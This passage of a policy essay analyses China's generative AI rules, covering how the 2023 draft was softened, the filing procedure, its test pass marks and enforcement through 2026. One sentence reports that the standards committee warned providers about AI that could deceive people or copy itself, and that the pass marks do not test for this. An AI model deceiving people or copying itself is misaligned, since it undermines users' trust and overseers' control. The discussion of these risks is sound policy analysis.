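Under the draft, the chatbot needed a security assessment and algorithm filing before launch. The company had to collect users' real identities and could not build profiles from their questions. It also had to be able to ensure the accuracy of training data it might never have seen. If the chatbot gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong cooking time for beans, the company had three months to prevent a repetition. Whether the draft covered the internal tool was less clear. Sheehan thought using the model was enough to bring the tool under the draft,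 while Sun and Zeng thought the tool fell outside it unless the engineers counted as the public.

Under the Interim Measures, the company is still responsible for the chatbot's output and must keep it within the political limits. It must also sign agreements with registered users and label generated images. It no longer has to retrain the model if the chatbot gives a wrong cooking time. Article 17 requires an assessment if the chatbot can sway opinion, and one that discusses the news with anyone could well qualify. The company would have a better case for avoiding the assessment if it limited the chatbot to oven settings, but the outcome would depend on how officials apply the test.

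The internal tool is now outside the rules, because the first sentence of Article 2 covers only services to the public. The exemption itself is awkwardly worded. It describes enterprises that have not offered generative AI to the public, and this company has offered a chatbot, so a literal reading might deny its engineers the exemption. Given the first sentence, it makes more sense to judge each use separately.

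The same model also runs the company's chatbot, so its training data must meet Article 7 anyway. Only extra training done solely for the internal tool, for example on old repair reports, is exempt. If those reports contain customers' names and addresses, the Personal Information Protection Law still applies to them. The deep synthesis rules could also apply if the tool runs as an online service, since those rules aren't limited to services for the public.

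### What the dates can show

Public comments closed on 10 May 2023. The CAC approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, thirteen days later. The heads of the seven agencies signed them on 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

The order that issued the measures records that the CAC approved them on 23 May and that the other six agencies consented, but not whether anyone changed the wording between May and July. The CAC may have accepted the softer text by 23 May, within six weeks of publishing the draft, or the other agencies may have secured the changes afterwards, in negotiations that lasted up to seven more weeks.

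Premier Li Qiang met executives from companies including Alibaba, Meituan and ByteDance on 12 July, but the meeting could not have changed the Interim Measures, because the agencies had signed the text two days earlier. That rules out one popular explanation for the changes. The meeting was the first of its kind on internet platforms since the new government took office in March, and Li called for "transparent, predictable" regulation, according to TechNode's *Chinese premier Li Qiang acknowledges vital role of platform economics in meeting* (2023). Stars and Stripes (2023) reported it as a sign that Beijing was ending its crackdown on technology companies as the economy weakened. The state-run Global Times noted that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, endorsed projects by ten internet companies the same day. The Interim Measures appeared a day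 later, and Jia and Wang connected the events. At most, the government timed the publication to follow the meeting.

The weak economy could still have mattered earlier. On 28 April, while the CAC was taking comments, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, met to discuss the economy. It called for attention to developing general AI, building an "innovation ecosystem" and preventing risks. The official questions and answers on the Interim Measures listed this statement first among the reasons for issuing them and did not mention the public comments. Chinese officials routinely justify new rules by citing the leadership, so this doesn't prove that the Politburo caused the change. But the CAC's superiors had publicly backed AI development almost four weeks before the CAC approved the text.

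### Objections, growth and the other ministries

The strongest evidence that critics influenced the July text is how closely the changes match their complaints. Lawyers and engineers had attacked the guarantees of truth, scholars had asked for a threshold for assessments, and the Han Kun lawyers had doubted the three-month deadline. All of these provisions changed. Kang argued, without success, that providers should not be held responsible as producers of the content. Sun and Zeng attribute several revisions to companies, including Baidu, SenseTime and the facial-recognition firm Megvii, and to research institutes under the industry ministry. Officials could read comments as they arrived, and some of the criticism was public in April, so they had longer to consider it than the thirteen days after the month-long comment period.

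The match between the objections and the July text shows more clearly which objections prevailed than why. The CAC could have ignored them, or another ministry could have made the same points in private. Cheng Ying, one of the draft's public critics, worked for the industry ministry's research institute, so it is hard to separate the industry's case from the ministry's.

The NDRC and the science ministry signed the July text, though neither had signed the CAC's earlier regulations on algorithms and deep synthesis. The China Project expected the science ministry to act as a counterweight to the CAC, and it took the listing of the two agencies above the industry and public security ministries as a sign of emphasis on innovation. The order is weaker evidence than the signatures themselves, because Chinese government documents normally list ministries in a fixed order of precedence. The July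 text also added the Science and Technology Progress Law as a legal basis and an article recognising the powers of other departments.

Attributing a particular clause to a particular signatory is still risky. The final text added a ban on using algorithms or data for monopolistic practices, much like the one Sheehan traced to the competition authority in the rules on recommendation algorithms, but this time that authority didn't sign. The drafters may have copied the clause from the earlier regulation.

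Kawashima gives the fullest account of why the draft was softened. He presumes that developers and other departments strongly resisted the draft, which was written by an agency tied to the Party's propaganda apparatus, and that supporters of AI development within the Party and government then pushed back. He thinks the Politburo meeting probably guided the revision, and he takes the six additional signatures as partial confirmation of the pushback.

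Kawashima sees the episode as part of a longer contest between officials who put control first and those who put innovation and growth first. The pro-growth officials were stronger until late 2020, and regulators hardly applied antitrust law to the big internet platforms, under a policy they called "tolerant and cautious" (包容审慎). The pro-control officials then became stronger, and in 2021 the authorities pursued Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. By spring 2022, falling share prices and the economic damage from the zero-Covid policy had turned policy back towards growth. Article 3 of the Interim Measures uses the phrase "tolerant and cautious" again. Kawashima also suggests that the army may have sided with innovation because of AI's military uses, but he puts a question mark on his diagram of the politics and gives no direct evidence of the army's role.

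His account explains why the CAC would yield so quickly to objections it could have overruled. But he infers what happened inside the government, and he assumes that the text of 23 May was already the one published in July. Most likely, the pressures combined. Critics identified the clauses that would not work, and the leadership's concern for growth gave other agencies a reason to insist on changing them. The CAC also had less need to hold firm on detail, because officials could later specify what "effective measures" meant through technical standards. Between May and July, the standards committee TC260 published plans for 48 new standards, three of them on generative AI.

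## How strict the softened rules have been in practice

Article 17 of the Interim Measures covers services that could sway opinion or organise people. For these services, the CAC developed a separate procedure that the article doesn't mention, called the generative AI filing. Whether the rules are lenient depends largely on how this procedure works.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A company that wants to open its own model to the public applies through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing nationally. If a company's app only calls a model that someone else has filed, the company can register with the local office, which is a shorter process. Once the app is live, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The kitchen-appliance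 maker with its own adapted model would need the national filing if its chatbot counted as able to sway opinion, but local registration would be enough if it rented a model already filed by another company.

The shorter route partly addresses an early criticism. Pi (2024) objected in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* that the Interim Measures gave the same duties to companies that build models and companies that build apps on them, and feared that small firms would bear the burden. Under the two-track system, most of the testing falls on the model's developer.

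The tests come from *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued on 29 February 2024. The applicant tests its own service or pays an outside firm to test it, then submits a report with its filing. If the company does its own testing, the report must be signed by its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part.

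The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of the Core Socialist Values, such as inciting subversion or harming the nation's image, and nine concern discrimination. Twelve cover commercial wrongs and violations of personal rights, including copyright infringement and defamation. The last two, that an answer is badly wrong or that it is useless, apply only to sensitive uses such as medical information.

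To test for these risks, the applicant compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) shows that the standard kept the same pass marks.

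| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

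A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It must also refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions it ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot silent about China. This limits the excessive guardrails that Triolo feared in 2023, although a bland official answer would still pass because it isn't a refusal.

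The test that decides whether a service can launch sets no pass mark for ordinary factual accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but an error such as a wrong opening date for a footbridge isn't among the 31 risks. The strictest demand in the April 2023 draft, that generated content be accurate, has thus almost disappeared from the test.

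The 2024 document also let an applicant report that it had not yet met a requirement, if it explained what it had done and how it planned to comply. Officials don't have to accept the explanation, and they also test the models by asking them questions. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision.

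### A licence or a signal of support

Although a Chinese filing (备案) is in principle only a record, the generative AI filing works more like a licence. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe it as an assessment that providers must pass before release. In practice, the CAC thus restored the requirement that the assessment come before launch, a timing that the July text had dropped.

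App stores help to enforce the requirement. At the end of July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed about 100 ChatGPT-related apps from its Chinese store. The removals show how firmly the authorities shut out unapproved foreign models, but they are weaker evidence of how Chinese developers were treated. By early September, according to press reports, eleven firms had won approval to offer their models to the public. Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first to open fully, after applying for and receiving government approval, according to Pi. Huawei's app store now checks specifically for filings and AI labels, the state news agency Xinhua reported in July 2026.

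By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) put the totals on 30 June at 988 and 598. Local registrations are growing much faster than national filings, which suggests that many companies now build on a model that has already passed rather than submit their own.

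Foreign companies can also complete the filing process. Apple's AI service, Apple Intelligence, has done so, and its filing now covers iPads and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The CAC evidently approves services often, but its announcements include only the services that succeed. They don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or weakened a product to pass.

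Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the regime is lenient. She says the Interim Measures and similar local legislation give the Chinese public little protection, and mainly serve to signal government support for AI to companies and investors and to coordinate the people who build it. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk that regulators respond too late to serious accidents.

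The technical standard supports part of her argument. Companies test themselves against it, and some of them, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the 2025 version. It is recommended rather than binding, though regulators use such standards to judge compliance. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, doubts whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

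Two recent court decisions also stop short of the strict liability that companies feared from Article 5 of the draft, because a provider that took proper care may avoid liability under both. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for companies, describes China's first case about an AI hallucination, in which the Hangzhou Internet Court classed generative AI as a service rather than a product. Chinese law holds producers liable for defective products even without fault, but someone harmed by a service usually has to prove fault. In a copyright case over the television character Ultraman, another Hangzhou court held that a platform could be liable if it profited from infringement and failed to take reasonable measures against it.

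Catastrophic risks receive even less attention. TC260 told providers in 2024 to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but none of the pass marks covers these abilities. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want regulators to require such evaluations, because the existing rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security.

Political content is different. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes in its introduction to a draft standard on training data that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. Developers must filter such material before training, test for it before launch and monitor for it afterwards. The 2024 document also required them to suspend users who entered banned material three times in a row or five times in a day.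 The 2025 standard lets providers set those numbers.

Angela Zhang is therefore right about accuracy and much of the protection owed to users, but her account fits political control less well. The CAC gave up little of that control in the July text, and the filing also let it check a model before the public could use it.

### Whether the rules held Chinese AI back

In 2023, Toner expected a shortage of usable data to hold Chinese developers back, and Schaefer said they could not legally compete under the draft. By December 2026, Chinese developers were only slightly behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind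 them.

These figures show that the rules as issued did not keep Chinese companies from getting near the frontier. They don't prove the forecasters wrong, because Toner and Schaefer were discussing a draft that never took effect, and the agencies removed the guarantees of truth that worried them most. The comparison with Amazon also doesn't show that Chinese regulation does no harm, since the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

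China's chip shortage makes it hard to measure any smaller handicap from the rules. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A shortage on that scale could explain a three-month gap even if the CAC's rules had no effect.

Distillation, by contrast, can narrow the gap between Chinese and American models. It means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can save much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted one American official who said Washington saw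 distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese models might be further behind without distillation, and the rules could be holding them back more than the present gap suggests.

The measures exempt work not offered to the public, so a slow review delays a model's launch but not the research behind it. Chinese users might wait months for a service whose underlying model was already close to the frontier, and a comparison of models would not show that delay.

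The rules also protect Chinese companies from competition. In early 2024, Pi found no foreign provider active in the Chinese market, so Chinese firms could look for customers at home without competing openly against ChatGPT. That market had grown to more than 700 million generative AI users by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to a report by the country's internet information centre cited in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

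No published study seems to measure what the filing costs companies, or how much political filtering reduces a model's general quality. The technical standard gives a rough idea of the work. A provider needs people to read at least 4,000 training items and 1,000 answers, refresh the test questions every month, and monitor the live service. The expense would be minor for a company like Alibaba, but for a start-up with one product, waiting months for approval could easily cost more than the tests.

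Companies' public statements can't settle how strict the rules have been in practice. Shen Juncheng of MiniMax told China Daily that the policy environment encourages technological progress while giving equal weight to development and governance. But MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, and the standard's main drafters include someone named Shen Juncheng. A company that depends on the CAC's approval also has little reason to criticize the agency in a state newspaper.

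### Stricter rules and enforcement since 2025

The Interim Measures are still in force more than three years after they were issued. The Cyberspace Administration of China cited them as the basis for its filings in November 2026, and Legal 500 mentions no amendment. The authorities have tightened control by adding other rules alongside them. The internet information centre counts about 20 AI-related regulations added between June 2025 and September 2026.

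The labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 affect almost every provider. AI-generated material must carry a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the material have to check for the hidden label and warn their users. A mandatory national standard specifies how to do this, so providers have less freedom than they do with filings, where the standard is only recommended.

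Since March 2026, separate measures have required ethics reviews of AI activities. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews most of them, and outside experts may have to review the riskiest, including models with a significant impact on public opinion. Because the reviews are not limited to services for the public, they could cover laboratories that the Interim Measures exempt, although an internal committee is a much lighter control than an assessment by the CAC.

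For chatbots that imitate human personalities or act as companions, the CAC again published a draft first, in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must tell users they are talking to a machine, guard against emotional dependence, and protect minors and other vulnerable people. The CAC kept the draft's core duties on dependence and minors, whereas in 2023 it had retreated on the requirement that content be truthful. It is less clear whether the CAC eased the details.

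These rules restore, for companion services, the protection against excessive reliance on AI that the agencies dropped for adults in July 2023. They also use the existing filing system, and one of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 was humanlike.

Enforcement became more visible in April 2026, when the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted failure to file or register, weak content review, missing labels and attempts to corrupt training data. By early July, according to Xinhua, officials had removed nine open-source datasets and acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. That product total is more than six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's lists, but it combines products that never filed with those that had other faults, and closures with milder measures.

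The second phase targeted fake news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The published examples were accounts that cloned public figures' faces and voices, and sites whose AI agents produced sexual material. The same report described the large chatbot companies as having tightened their own review. The campaign shows that unfiled or pornographic apps now run a real risk of official action, but it does not show that the CAC has become harsher towards Baidu or Alibaba.

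China still has no general AI law. The State Council's plan for 2023 called for a draft, and the National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. Legislators made a smaller change in October 2025, when they added an article to the Cybersecurity Law that commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. The article gives the CAC's rules a firmer statutory basis but imposes few specific duties on companies.

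Scholars have written their own drafts. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Another, from the China University of Political Science and Law, would grade duties by risk and set out liability more fully. In September 2026, Zheng Ning of the Communication University of China told China Daily that the rules should make clearer what developers, operators and users are each responsible for. Critics had raised the same problem in spring 2023 about Article 5 of the draft Measures.
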